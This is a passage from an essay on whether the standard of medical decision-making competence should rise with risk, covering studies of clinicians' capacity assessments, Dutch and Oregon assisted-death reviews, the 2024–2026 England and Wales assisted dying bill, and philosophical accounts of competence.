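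This is the clearest case for the rising-evidence version, and it does not require Joe to have more ability to refuse than to accept. But if the psychiatrist insists on 75%, she will act on his yes and not on his no, even though she thinks he is probably competent, so she cannot honestly tell him that he is incompetent. She also faces Lawlor's problem again. She now knows she would not act on his refusal, so asking Joe what he wants would be deceptive unless his sister might really uphold his answer.

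## What assessors do, and requests for assisted death, since 2006

Defenders of sliding scales often argue that doctors already use one. Berens and Kim found this argument in 17 of the 41 publications they reviewed, more often than any other argument for a threshold that rises with risk. A common practice can still be a bad one, but it is worth knowing whether doctors do use a sliding scale and, if so, which version.

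### An experiment with videotapes

Scott Kim and colleagues tested the claim in 2006 by randomly assigning 99 clinicians to watch one of two videotaped capacity interviews. Of these, 52 watched an interview about a randomised trial of a drug, and 47 watched one about a trial of neurosurgery. The two groups judged capacity differently, and their perceptions of each trial's risk accounted for the difference. Kim and colleagues concluded that clinicians require more capacity when the risk is higher.

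As with the 2011 study of people with Alzheimer's disease, difficulty might explain the result as well as risk. The finding about perceived risk counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because someone who thinks a trial is dangerous may also think it is complicated.

The experiment cannot separate the rising-ability version from the rising-evidence version, since both predict stricter verdicts on the riskier trial. Suppose a clinician watches the tape and puts the person's ability at 55, but could easily be off by ten points (these figures are invented). If she sets the threshold at 50 for the drug trial and 60 for the surgery, she finds him competent to join only the drug trial. If she keeps the threshold at 50 for both, there is roughly a 70% chance that he meets it. That is enough if she wants to be 60% sure before he joins the drug trial, but too little if she wants to be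 90% sure before he has surgery, so she again finds him competent to join only the drug trial.

A longer interview could distinguish the two versions if it convinced her that his ability was very close to 55. She would then let him join either trial if she had only wanted better evidence, but would still keep him out of the surgical one if she had raised the threshold to 60.

Viewers of the tapes could not ask another question or call a colleague, so their judgments could not show whether scrutiny rises with risk. The comparison also did not test the asymmetry between accepting and refusing, because Kim and colleagues compared two different trials. A rule that set one standard for each decision, whether the person accepted or refused, would have produced the same result.

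Clinicians who watched the same tape also disagreed considerably, and nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians explained why. So whether a person was judged competent depended partly on who assessed him.

Many assessors learned a sliding scale from *Assessing Competence to Consent to Treatment* (1998), by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. Grisso and Appelbaum picture a balance between the patient's autonomy and her protection, which starts out favouring autonomy. The assessor shifts it towards protection as the patient's choice becomes more dangerous, so she needs more ability to keep the right to decide. The book won a major award from American psychiatrists (Norko 2000, *Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum present "Frontiers of Decision Making Competence"*). Assessors can tell from the image which way to shift the balance but not how far, which may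 be one reason why clinicians who accept it still disagree.

### Who gets an assessment

In hospitals, risk also affects whether anyone assesses a patient. *Going home?*, a 2014 study of people with dementia leaving hospital, compared what staff said in interviews with what researchers saw them do. Staff tended not to assess patients who agreed with the team's plan. They were likely to find that patients who disagreed lacked capacity, and their worries about risk influenced these findings. A liaison psychiatry nurse (one who works with patients on general wards) said that staff assessed capacity when they wanted to make "a decision that the person's not going to like". She thought it might be better to assess everybody on the ward routinely.

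Lawlor and Pugh would accept that staff look more closely at patients who disagree. But if disagreeing itself counts towards failing the assessment, staff are doing what Roth and colleagues described in 1977. The study does not show how often these judgements were wrong. Some people with dementia disagree with a discharge plan because they no longer realise how much help they need.

Psychiatrists who specialise in difficult capacity cases disagree about how risk should affect an assessment. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, interviewed 26 liaison psychiatrists from England, Scotland and New Zealand about 73 of their hardest assessments. Several said that they raised the threshold as the risk rose, and some cited the literature in support. Others wanted stronger evidence of capacity instead. Some were uneasy about the idea because it seemed to make a patient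 with poor memory prove her capacity when the law presumes it. Nearly all agreed that a riskier decision obliged them to assess more intensively and to do more to support the patient.

One of Kane and colleagues' cases closely resembles the example Culver and Gert used to make the rising-ability version look absurd, in which two doctors agree about a patient's mind but not about the danger he faces. An assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing, who wanted to choose her own food, lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Staff had also become more flexible about her mealtimes, so her state of mind may have improved, but Kane and colleagues report that the change in risk mattered to the new verdict.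 Whether this is absurd depends on whether the psychiatrist was describing her abilities or deciding how much risk to let her take.

The interviews also show that clinicians do not always assess capacity when a patient is in danger. One psychiatrist described ward staff letting angry patients leave without asking for a psychiatric opinion, although the patients were probably impaired by drugs or withdrawal. Leaving was risky for the patients, but it suited the staff. Other psychiatrists saw little point in a thorough assessment when nobody could act on the result, for example because it would be impractical to force years of dialysis on someone who resisted. When a patient refused emergency care after harming herself, one psychiatrist first set the question of capacity aside and tried to help. If she then agreed to treatment, he did not return to the question.

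That last approach is humane, and it is the asymmetry of scrutiny in its purest form.

Kane and colleagues asked for hard cases, so their interviews provide little evidence about ordinary ones, and psychiatrists may not describe their own reasoning accurately. But the psychiatrists were frank about their biases. Some feared litigation or criticism if a patient came to harm. One admitted having "a much lower threshold" than colleagues for finding people capable, and attributed this to valuing autonomy more. Another would not assess women who wanted late abortions, because his religious and moral beliefs would affect the result.

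In *Physicians' personal values in determining medical decision-making capacity*, Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno (2015) found a similar pattern in a survey comparing doctors' values with their use of risk-relative standards. Doctors who cared more about achievement, controlling resources, saving face and not upsetting other people were more likely to apply stricter standards to riskier interventions. Those who cared more about pleasure, obeying rules and everyone's welfare were more likely to apply the same standard whatever the consequences. About a quarter of the doctors did not recognise that their values affected their assessments.

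With so many values under comparison, some of these links may be due to chance, and a correlation does not establish that a doctor's values cause her to adopt a sliding scale. The result still bears on Saks's question of who should define harm. A patient could face a higher standard partly because her doctor worries more than most about losing face, which has nothing to do with the patient's abilities or the danger she is in.

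### When the dangerous choice is to ask

Refusing treatment is usually the dangerous choice in the cases philosophers discuss, but sometimes requesting it is more dangerous. A psychiatrist in Kane and colleagues' study assessed a man in chronic pain who demanded that surgeons amputate his leg, although his own surgeon preferred to avoid it. The psychiatrist thought the man's need to win the argument was driving his choice, but that he had always been like this, and found him capable. The man had the operation and did very well.

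Requests for assisted death, in which a doctor gives a patient lethal drugs or supplies them for her to take, are the extreme case. If the standard of competence depends on the option chosen, it is highest for making the request and almost absent for withdrawing it. A patient could then be competent to withdraw a request for death but not to make one. Few people find this version of the asymmetry troubling, because withdrawing a request only leaves things as they were.

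If doctors wrongly judge that Joe is not competent to refuse his operation, they may operate on him against his will. But if they wrongly judge that a dying woman is not competent to request death, they decline to act, and nobody touches her body without her consent. Pugh's main reason for thinking it worse to override a refusal than an acceptance therefore doesn't apply to her, though she may have to endure months of suffering that she had good reason to escape. Wrongly honouring her request is as bad as wrongly honouring Joe's refusal, and just as irreversible. Anyone who thinks that risk should raise the standard of competence, or the evidence required, should expect that to happen with requests for assisted death.

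The Netherlands has the longest record. Patients there with psychiatric disorders have been eligible for assisted death since the 1990s (van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues, *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering*, 2022). Doctors must report every case, and regional review committees examine it after the death. Doernberg, Peteet and Kim (2016) studied the committees' published summaries of 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014, looking for discussion of the four abilities that assessors usually consider.

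- In 36 cases (55%), the summary gave only an overall judgement of the patient's capacity, even for some patients with psychotic disorders.
- In 21 cases (32%), it contained evidence about particular abilities.
- In 5 cases (8%), it mentioned all four.
- In 8 cases (12%), doctors disagreed about capacity. The committees generally accepted the view of the doctor who carried out the euthanasia, even when nobody explained the disagreement.

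In one case, the doctors noted that the patient lacked some of the abilities but still judged the patient capable. Doernberg and colleagues concluded that the summaries do not show doctors setting a high threshold for capacity. They acknowledged that the records might lack detail, but thought it more likely that the practice reflects the committees' view of what the law requires.

The summaries are weak evidence about how high Dutch doctors set the threshold. They cover only patients who died, so they leave out anyone a doctor turned away for lack of capacity. The committees also publish only a selection of cases (Bosma, Mink and colleagues, 2024, *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide*). The summaries are stronger evidence about oversight, because an outsider could not tell from most of them whether doctors had held these patients to a higher standard of capacity than someone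 accepting an antidepressant.

*Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, a 2018 review of nine cases involving people with intellectual disabilities or autism, also found that the system leaves great responsibility to individual doctors. It quotes the committees' 2015 code, which defines competence as being able to understand one's situation and prognosis, consider the alternatives and assess the implications. Assessors look for much the same abilities in patients deciding about ordinary operations.

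Assisted death in dementia does not always depend on the patient's current competence. Van den Bosch, Marijnissen and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Decisional Competence in Dementia*, examined 60 summaries of such deaths from 2012 to 2021. Forty patients were competent when they died. The other twenty were not, and had made their request earlier in a written directive. For them, the question was whether to follow a choice they could no longer confirm or withdraw.

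There is also little sign of heavier scrutiny in Oregon, where doctors can prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a 2024 review, reports that doctors there referred only three patients, fewer than 1%, for a psychiatric opinion in 2022. It also says that riskier decisions require more evidence of capacity "and/or" a greater degree of it, so it does not choose between the two versions of the risk-relative standard.

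Clinicians disagree about what a better assessment would involve. According to Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying*, John Peteet, a co-author of the Dutch study, thinks psychiatrists may have to go beyond Appelbaum and Grisso's standards, because emotional abilities matter here as well as cognitive ones. This would add a new kind of ability to the test, whereas the rising-ability version requires more of the old ones. It is relevant to Culver and Gert's depressed man, who understood everything and still wanted to die. By contrast, Shaw, Trachsel and Elger (2018), in *Assessment of decision-making capacity in patients requesting assisted suicide*, find prevailing attitudes to dying patients too paternalistic and argue that nobody should presume that depression makes a patient unable to consent. Both positions can be right, but they conflict when a patient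 understands well and her hopelessness may or may not be part of her illness.

### The assisted dying bill for England and Wales

The same dispute reached Parliament with the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced in 2024. It would have let adults with less than six months to live get help to die if two doctors and an expert panel approved their application. Applicants had to have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, whose test is no stricter for more serious decisions.

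England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, however, told MPs in January 2025 that under the Act, "the more serious the decision, the greater the level of capacity" a person is expected to have (Hansard, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, 2025). That is almost word for word Lord Donaldson's rule in Re T, which Parliament left out of the Act. In the same session he described practice more accurately, saying that nobody calls a psychiatrist before setting a broken finger, but that doctors who are unsure of a patient's capacity are much more cautious about open-heart surgery.

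Whitty later wrote to the committee to correct himself. Today's Wills and Probate's *Chris Whitty admits error in assisted dying evidence to MPs* reports that Danny Kruger, an MP who opposed the bill, complained that the letter came too late. MPs had already voted down amendments to tighten the assessment of capacity, and Kruger said that they had relied on Whitty's mistake. By the time Whitty appeared before a House of Lords committee in November 2025, he had moved from the rising-ability version to the rising-scrutiny version. UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) records him saying that for a more complex decision someone must take "even greater pains" to make sure that the patient has capacity.

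Supporters of using the Act mainly had practical reasons. Whitty told MPs that doctors and nurses use it every day, that the courts have clarified its ambiguities, and that six or seven doctors asked about the same patient would nearly always agree. He told the Lords that a second test would cause confusion, because a doctor might discuss a risky operation with a frail patient under one law and then discuss assisted dying with the patient in the next bed under another.

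Two lawyers gave similar evidence that morning, according to UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing. Nicholas Mostyn, a retired judge with Parkinson's disease, said that the Court of Protection routinely decides questions of capacity. He counted 12 steps in the bill's procedure and six experts who would have to be satisfied, and estimated that the process would take him six months, all the time he would have left. Max Hill, a former director of public prosecutions, feared that a new test would make things too complicated.

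Opponents of the bill answered that the Act's presumption of capacity set "a low bar" for a decision to end one's life, as one member of the Commons committee put it in Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2025). Gareth Owen, a professor of psychiatry at King's College London, disputed the claim about reliability. Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Fourteenth sitting) Debate* (2025) quotes his evidence that the Act works quite reliably at present, but that assessors will agree less about a decision as profound and novel as ending one's own life. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives his view some support, since clinicians disagreed considerably about far more familiar decisions. Whitty could reply that most patients are clear cases, though he conceded that a small but important number are not.

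The most detailed criticism came from people who were neutral about assisted dying. Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2025), in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, argue that the Act exists mainly to let others care for people who cannot consent. A surrogate's decision could never stand in for a patient's own request to die, so principles that suit the Act produce odd results in the bill:

- If an assessor cannot resolve a doubt about the patient's capacity, he must conclude that she has it.
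- Assessors must take all practicable steps to help her make the decision, and so would have a duty to support her in deciding to end her life.
- If she cannot weigh the information but no impairment of her mind or brain explains why, the law treats her as capable. Pressure from her family might be the real cause.

They also point out that no court has said what a person must understand to make this decision, and that no validated test exists for assessing it.

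Owen and colleagues proposed writing a separate test into the bill, closely modelled on the Act. It would drop the presumption of capacity, so the doctors and the panel would have to be satisfied that the patient had capacity. It would also list the relevant information and require assessors to consult people who knew her circumstances. These changes call for better evidence and more scrutiny, but they do not demand greater ability of the patient than the Act does, so in the terms of the philosophical debate they leave the threshold unchanged.

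Dropping the presumption would also change less than the debate suggests. If a panel thinks a patient is 60% likely to have capacity, she passes under the Act and would presumably pass under the amended bill, since "satisfied" in English civil law ordinarily means satisfied on the balance of probabilities. If the panel thinks she is 40% likely to have it, she fails under both. The results differ only when the panel cannot say whether she is more likely to have capacity or to lack it. By the rule in the previous section, someone who thinks that helping an incompetent person to die is 19 times as bad as turning a competent one away should want 95% confidence that the patient has capacity, which neither side proposed.

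Defenders of the Act can say that the bill already dealt with the worry about scrutiny, since it required several people to consider capacity and sent doubtful cases to a specialist. Owen and colleagues accept that this arguably makes part of the presumption irrelevant, because nobody could use it as a reason not to assess. They object to what happens when doubt remains after the assessments. They have the better argument, because the presumption in the Act protects people from having others run their lives. A patient who asks for lethal drugs and fails the test keeps control of everything else, so the presumption has much less to protect.

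Whitty's example of two patients in neighbouring beds does not refute this. The patient choosing a risky operation hopes to live, and if she turns out to lack capacity, the surgeon may still operate in her best interests. For the patient requesting assisted death, consent is the only thing that could make the doctor's act lawful. That is a reason to be surer of the consent, even if both patients need the same abilities.

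Leadbeater's bill passed the Commons in 2025 by 23 votes but ran out of time in the House of Lords. *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that opponents there had proposed hundreds of amendments. Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, reintroduced the bill in 2026. The day before the Commons voted on it, Mental Capacity Law and Policy pointed out that the new version still imported the Act's duty to support people in making decisions. On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270. *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Royal College of Psychiatrists had "serious concerns" about safeguards for people with mental illness, and that other opponents feared coercion and doubted doctors' predictions of how long patients would live.

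Edwards said that another attempt would follow, and a month later the lawyer Alexandra Mullock argued the same in *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt* (2026). In December 2026, helping someone end their life remains a crime in England and Wales.

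## Competence as a fact about the person or a verdict on who decides, 1990 to 2026

The psychiatrist who found the woman with anorexia capable of choosing her own food was either describing her mind or deciding how much danger to allow. Much of the dispute over sliding scales is about which of the two a psychiatrist does in finding someone competent.

On one view, competence is a fact about a person's abilities, so a doctor who finds a patient competent to decide about an operation must still ask whether anything could justify overriding him. On the other view, calling the patient competent means that the decision is his. His abilities are one reason to call him competent, and the danger he faces may be a reason not to. Buchanan and Brock took the second view. They called the first a "two-step model" because the doctor judges the patient's ability first and his authority to decide afterwards.

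The choice between these views need not change what happens to Joe. A doctor who separates the questions might tell him, "You are able to decide this, but we are going to stop you." A doctor who combines them would say, "You are not able to decide this." Both would then operate, but the first would have to defend overriding a competent person's decision, and the second would have to defend the claim that Joe is not competent.

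### Two questions or one

Culver and Gert hold that incompetence is neither necessary nor sufficient for overruling a patient. It is not necessary because they would treat a depressed man who understands everything and refuses to eat. It is not sufficient because an incompetent patient may refuse something that a sensible person could also refuse. In that case they would appoint a proxy, who could override her refusal only if she would clearly have consented had she been competent.

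They point out that American law already separated the questions in one area. In 1990 state laws based detention in a psychiatric hospital on whether a person had a mental disorder and was a serious and immediate danger to herself or others. Apart from Utah's, hardly any also required that she be incompetent to refuse admission. The example also helps their opponents, because it shows how much power doctors can have when a patient's competence does not limit what they may do.

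The philosophers Carl Elliott and Mark Wicclair made the objection explicit in 1991. Elliott wrote that the sliding scale "conflates two different questions": whether the patient is competent and whether others should respect her decision. Berens and Kim found this objection in 8 of the 41 publications they reviewed.

Brock again answered that a finding of competence settles who decides, so ability and risk both bear on a single question. He and Buchanan had considered the two-step model and preferred their own.

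This answers the charge of confusion, but the scale can still mislead patients. A patient who is told she is not competent will naturally take this as a claim about her mind. If the finding rests partly on the danger of her choice, she may never learn that, with the same abilities, she would have been found competent to make a less dangerous one.

Culver and Gert also give an example of what can happen when courts let other considerations into the definition of competence. In Rivers v. Katz (1986), New York's highest court held that doctors could not give competent patients antipsychotic drugs against their wishes. The court described competence as the capacity to comprehend the consequences of a decision, but then approvingly cited a list of eight factors that included the absence of any "interfering pathologic motivational pressure". Culver and Gert thought that a doctor who strongly disagreed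 with a refusal could nearly always find such pressure, so the ruling gave patients less freedom than it appeared to.

### Is the promise empty?

Doctors promise not to override competent patients for their own good. Wicclair argued that the sliding scale makes this promise a tautology, true by definition, because it then commits doctors only to not overriding people whom they have no good reason to override. Culver and Gert called this "mere verbal adherence" to the principle. Years after Wicclair, DeMarco called the promise meaningless under a moving threshold.

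Brock accepted that his view would be empty if doctors could find a patient incompetent simply because they thought it right to set her choice aside. But his view also requires them to show that her understanding and reasoning fall short. With the thresholds in Joe's example, a patient with an ability of 80 may refuse the operation and die, whatever the doctors think, so the view does limit when doctors can interfere.

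The reply works only if the threshold stops rising at a level patients can reach, and it protects them only as far as that highest standard is definite. Wicclair feared that people who favour paternalism would set standards "arbitrarily and unattainably high". Buchanan and Brock wrote of a maximal level of competence, but naming a level does not specify what a patient must be able to do to meet it. In 2004 another critic, Parker, complained that most accounts of risk-related standards never describe what the different standards would look like.

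Culver and Gert's alternative also draws a vague line. They would let doctors override a competent patient only when a refusal risks death or serious, permanent injury without adequate reason. Extreme cases are easy. A man who wants his leg amputated to cure a slightly painful wart has a reason, but nobody deciding rationally would think it adequate. In harder cases, the patient is worse off than under Brock's rule, where she can try to meet a standard of understanding by asking questions and thinking longer. To avoid being found irrational, she has to change her mind or show that other people share her reasons.

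### What Berens and Kim found

Berens and Kim wanted to know how much of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about what competence is. They searched three databases up to February 2022 and found 1,058 publications, of which 28 argued for or against risk-sensitive assessment. They added 13 more found in other ways. Both authors helped build the scheme for classifying the arguments and assumptions in these 41 publications.

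The table shows how many of the 22 publications that supported a threshold rising with risk held each view of competence. The totals vary because Berens and Kim classified a publication only when its position was clear.

| Question about competence | Of those answering yes, how many supported a rising threshold | Of those answering no, how many did |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on anything besides the person's abilities? | 16 of 17 | 0 of 9 |
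| Does a single judgement settle both competence and authority? | 12 of 12 | 0 of 7 |
| Does being competent imply having the authority to decide? | 14 of 17 | 0 of 7 |
| Is it about the specific choice, rather than a type of decision? | 14 of 17 | 1 of 7 |

How a publication defined well-being mattered less. Of the 15 that relied mainly on a shared standard of what is good for patients, 12 supported a rising threshold, compared with 2 of the 6 that relied mainly on the patient's own view.

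The top row is close to a matter of definition, because anyone who thinks that competence depends only on abilities has already ruled out a threshold that depends on risk. Only Lawlor's publication accepted outside factors and still rejected a rising threshold, which he thought coherent but of little use. The figures are also counts of publications, not people. Wicclair wrote three of the seven that separated competence from authority, and Brock wrote or co-wrote three of the twelve that combined them. Kim himself wrote one of the 22 publications in favour of a rising threshold.

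The table therefore shows that these opinions go together, but not which leads to the other. A writer may favour a rising threshold because she thinks competence settles who decides. Or she may adopt that idea of competence because she wants to protect patients like Joe without admitting that doctors override competent people. Berens and Kim conclude only that at least some of the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions.

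### Where a fixed threshold would come from

Critics of the sliding scale object that its standard depends on values, but their own accounts also need a standard. Culver and Gert require a patient to understand "adequately", without saying how much understanding is adequate. Govert den Hartogh made this point in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2016).

Den Hartogh favours what he calls a multi-dimensional view, on which whether to respect a choice depends on other things as well as ability. He notes that both on this view and with a fixed threshold, there is a point on the scale of ability at which we are prepared to give someone authority over a particular decision. The multi-dimensional view can explain where that point lies, because more ability may be needed to outweigh a greater harm. A supporter of a fixed threshold has to find the point without considering harm,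 and den Hartogh thought that nobody had yet done so plausibly.

The difficulty is real, because a scale of ability does not mark any level as enough. Similarly, a list of people's heights does not show who is too tall for a doorway until we know the doorway's height. Pugh and Douglas would say that the threshold is there to protect autonomy, since a patient needs enough ability to make the decision her own, but an assessor still has to work out whether Joe's score of 50 meets it. The general agreement that most adults must pass sets only an upper limit on the threshold.

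Den Hartogh also worried about applying a fixed threshold consistently. He thought that if doctors stopped presuming competence and examined everyone, even patients nobody had reason to doubt, the result would be "paternalistic in the extreme". Defenders of a fixed threshold can avoid this by letting risk affect how closely doctors examine competence, as Lawlor and Pugh do.

Berens and Kim list den Hartogh both among the supporters of a threshold that rises with risk and among those who think such a threshold makes respect for competent choices a tautology. The two positions are compatible, because if doctors weigh ability together with harm, "competent" is only a name for the result, and protection depends on how well they weigh. Den Hartogh still rejects the asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment, because he would set the threshold by the risk of the whole decision.

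### Risk measured by the patient's own values

Joseph Roberts, a political philosopher, accepts that competence determines who decides, but tries to keep the assessor's values from determining what counts as a risk. In *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2018), he proposes that medical ethics should rely on competence instead of autonomy to protect patients. Philosophers disagree about autonomy, and under many of their theories, people who should clearly make their own decisions would not count as autonomous.

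For Roberts, competence consists of the abilities to acquire knowledge, to work out how to achieve one's ends, and to form and revise a plan of life. Someone who shows enough of these abilities for a given choice gains a right that others not permanently block the choice, delay it, or keep checking whether she is competent to make it. The last two protections matter because plans depend on timing. If a surgeon could demand another psychiatric interview every time a patient asked for an operation, the patient might never have it, even though nobody had refused. Supporters of the rising-scrutiny version need a similar limit.

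For Roberts, how much ability a patient needs to be competent depends on risk, which he measures by how badly an outcome would damage the patient's own plans. He compares two people who ask for medically unnecessary amputations. One, a magician who does card tricks and works as a barista, wants to lose a hand but still dreams of performing full-time and hates depending on others. The other, Sandra, has wanted to lose a leg for years, has tried living with crutches and a wheelchair, and accepts the inconvenience. Roberts sets a low threshold for Sandra, who passes, and a high one for the magician, who fails even though he has enough ability to meet Sandra's threshold.

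This is a good answer to Saks's question about who should define harm. It would also change who faces the asymmetry, although Roberts does not discuss this effect. Joe, who wants to live, would need more ability to refuse his operation than to accept it. A patient worn out by dialysis who wants to die at home might need more ability to continue treatment than to stop it.

But the assessor has to find out what the patient values, and is likely to be least sure of this when the patient's abilities are in doubt. The magician says that he no longer wants the hand to be part of him. The psychiatrist treats his dream of performing full-time as his real plan and this wish as a departure from it, when it could be a change of plan. Responding to a similar worry, Roberts argues that respecting autonomy is more than leaving people alone, so protecting a person's values can sometimes mean restricting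 her choices, but this helps only if the assessor has identified those values correctly.

### Harmful choices as evidence

The Otago philosopher Neil Pickering, who later called risk-related standards a nonsense, gave harm a different role in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence* (2021). He and his co-authors argue that when someone makes or considers a choice that seems seriously harmful to her, others should in some cases judge her incapable of making it. English law is more cautious, and in a 2015 case about a woman known as C, who had refused dialysis, the judge held that a potentially fatal choice is not in itself evidence of incapacity.

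Pickering and his co-authors call their view externalism because the judgement of competence depends partly on things outside the person's thinking. Whether this view conflicts with Pickering's later attack on the sliding scale depends on the role of harm. If the harm is evidence about Joe's abilities, his refusal can make his doctors doubt those abilities without raising the level he needs. If the harm helps to determine how much ability is enough, it plays the same role as risk in Buchanan and Brock's rule.

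If harm is only evidence of Joe's ability, doctors may reach different conclusions after a yes and a no because the two answers are different evidence. Once they know exactly how able he is, his answer adds no evidence, and he is competent to give both answers or neither. If harm helps to determine how much ability he needs, the asymmetry remains even when they know everything about his mind.

Either way, assessors need to know which choices are harmful. Schantz and Fox argue in *The Nature of Harm* that philosophers' understanding of harm remains deeply incomplete after fifty years of debate. Assessors can recognize that dying of a curable infection is usually harmful without a complete theory. They need one most in cases like C's, where the patient and her doctors may disagree about whether death would harm her.

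### Refusing without comparing

All these proposals assume that a patient must compare her options before she can refuse one competently. Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021), in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, reject this assumption. They describe Mrs P, a 77-year-old woman with dementia and kidney disease who has stopped eating and taking her medicines. Dialysis and a feeding tube would probably allow her to leave hospital. She says she "just wants to die" and wants no more procedures or tubes.

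Mrs P's doctors decide that she lacks capacity, partly because she cannot say why she has a catheter in her chest and partly because refusing treatment will kill her. Her daughter consents for her. Staff have to sedate and restrain Mrs P for the treatment, and she pulls out the catheter.

Navin and colleagues agree that Mrs P cannot compare her options, but think that she may be able to refuse in two other ways:

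- In a burdens-based refusal, the patient objects to at least one burden of every treatment on offer, so strongly that no foreseeable benefit could make up for it.
- In a goals-based refusal, she has an overriding goal, such as going home or letting her illness take its course, that treatment would prevent.

They compare Mrs P with someone who hates moving house so much that he will not consider another home. He does not need to know the size or price of the houses he rejects, because he would have to move to live in any of them. Similarly, she may not need to know how one feeding tube differs from another if she rejects all tubes.

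Before accepting such a refusal, doctors would have to confirm that she gives the same reason consistently, that nobody is coercing her, that the refusal does not come from a delusion or mental illness, and that she understands in a general way how grave the consequences could be. These conditions protect her, but the last brings back some of the comparison, because she needs some idea of what treatment could offer to know that avoiding tubes matters more to her than any of it. Navin and colleagues have shown that the comparison can be much cruder than doctors usually require, and their argument may need no more than that.

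Navin and colleagues' account can reverse the usual asymmetry. Mrs P may be competent to refuse dialysis even if she is not competent to accept it, though they leave open whether the simpler abilities that support refusal could also support consent. They note that their view can conflict with the sliding scale by letting a patient with weak abilities make a fatal choice. The patient's authority comes from the strength of her objection or goal, and the danger of the choice does not reduce it.

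The account does not cover everyone who dreads a treatment. Culver and Gert describe a patient who wanted to be cured but could not bring himself to agree to ECT, and who called his own fear stupid. He might feel as strongly as Mrs P, but he does not believe that avoiding ECT is worth dying for.

### Doing without competence

Fogal and Schwan regard the two new kinds of capacity as a small change to the usual approach, because each still produces a yes-or-no verdict that settles who decides. They want to abandon such verdicts. Their argument starts from two invented patients, Hansel and Gretel, who both have moderate paranoia and mania and an infected toe. Doctors advise both to have the toe amputated. Both distrust the doctors, do not believe the operation is necessary, dislike the thought of losing a toe, and refuse.

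Hansel and Gretel have identical abilities and face equally difficult decisions. But Hansel has other illnesses, and another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's next bout would be treatable. Fogal and Schwan think doctors should override Hansel's decision and respect Gretel's. Under a threshold that rises with risk, he would count as incompetent and she as competent, which would allow this, but Fogal and Schwan see three problems with this approach.

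Competence is supposed to track autonomy, and Hansel's refusal is no less autonomous than Gretel's. High stakes can affect someone's autonomy indirectly. Fogal and Schwan imagine a poker player who compulsively folds when the bets are high, so his ability to follow his own judgement depends on the size of the bet. Hansel and Gretel do not differ in this way.

If doctors respect Gretel's refusal because it is autonomous, overriding Hansel's equally autonomous refusal is paternalism, although the finding of incompetence hides this. If Hansel's refusal is not autonomous enough to count, neither is Gretel's, and since the operation would be good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should respect her refusal.

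The third problem is that if the assessor has already weighed autonomy against welfare to reach a finding of competence, the finding is only the conclusion of that weighing and cannot justify giving someone authority. Elliott and Wicclair raised the same objection, but Wicclair responded by keeping competence and removing risk from it, whereas Fogal and Schwan would remove the verdict.

A supporter of the rising-evidence version can treat Hansel and Gretel differently without claiming that they differ in autonomy. Suppose the doctors think each patient is 70% likely to be above a fixed threshold. If wrongly honouring Gretel's refusal would be about as bad as wrongly overriding it, 50% confidence is enough, and they honour it. If wrongly honouring Hansel's refusal would be three times as bad as wrongly overriding it, they need 75%, so they override it. This works only while the doctors are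 unsure, because if they knew both patients were just above the threshold, they would have to respect both refusals.

Fogal and Schwan want to replace the verdict with a tested measure of how autonomous a decision is, expressed in degrees. Doctors would weigh the result against the patient's welfare and values, the harm of forcing treatment, and fairness, and write down their reasons. Hansel's autonomy would count for as much as Gretel's, but saving his life would count for more than sparing her a treatable infection. If a patient's decision were autonomous enough, by a standard most adults could meet, it would settle the matter whatever the stakes.

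This upper level protects ordinary patients, but somebody must decide where to set it, which raises den Hartogh's question again. Buchanan and Brock's fear of abuse also applies to everyone below it, because doctors would openly have the power to override them. Fogal and Schwan reply that doctors already override such patients by declaring that they lack capacity. Written reasons would at least show the patient that the dispute is about how much her life should count against her wishes. Fogal and Schwan do not say how the law should change.

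Under their proposal, Joe is equally autonomous whether he accepts or refuses. His doctors may still act on his acceptance and override his refusal, but they would not tell him that he can make one choice but not the other. Lawlor's point about sham offers still applies. If the doctors already know that they will override a refusal, they should not ask him as though the decision were his.

### Two rights instead of one

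Competent people have the right to give others permission, for example to operate on them, and the right to demand that nobody overrule their decisions for their own good. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that both sides have wrongly assumed that the same abilities give a person both rights. They think the second right requires much more ability than the first.

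They are as critical of the sliding scale as Wicclair was. A juggler may manage three balls but not four, because four are harder. Making the balls more dangerous does not by itself change her ability. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who understands that she needs her appendix out to survive, but cannot follow the small risks and benefits of an extra X-ray. A standard based on the danger of the decision could count her competent only for the X-ray, the decision she does not understand.

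In their account, the power to give permission depends on the capacity to value something, not just to want it. A person who values her marriage thinks it worthwhile, has feelings about it that she regards as fitting, and treats it as a reason to act. Giving permission lets her shape her life around what she values, which is good for her even if her memory is poor.

The benefit of freedom to a patient cannot explain why others may not overrule her, because a paternalist could weigh that benefit against the harm she risks and interfere whenever the harm is greater. Bromwich and Millum therefore base the right against paternalism on the capacity to be responsible for one's actions. Someone who has it can knowingly refuse help and accept the consequences, and others should then normally not count the harm to her when deciding whether to interfere. To have this capacity, she must understand the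 relevant facts, see how they apply to her, and reason from her values.

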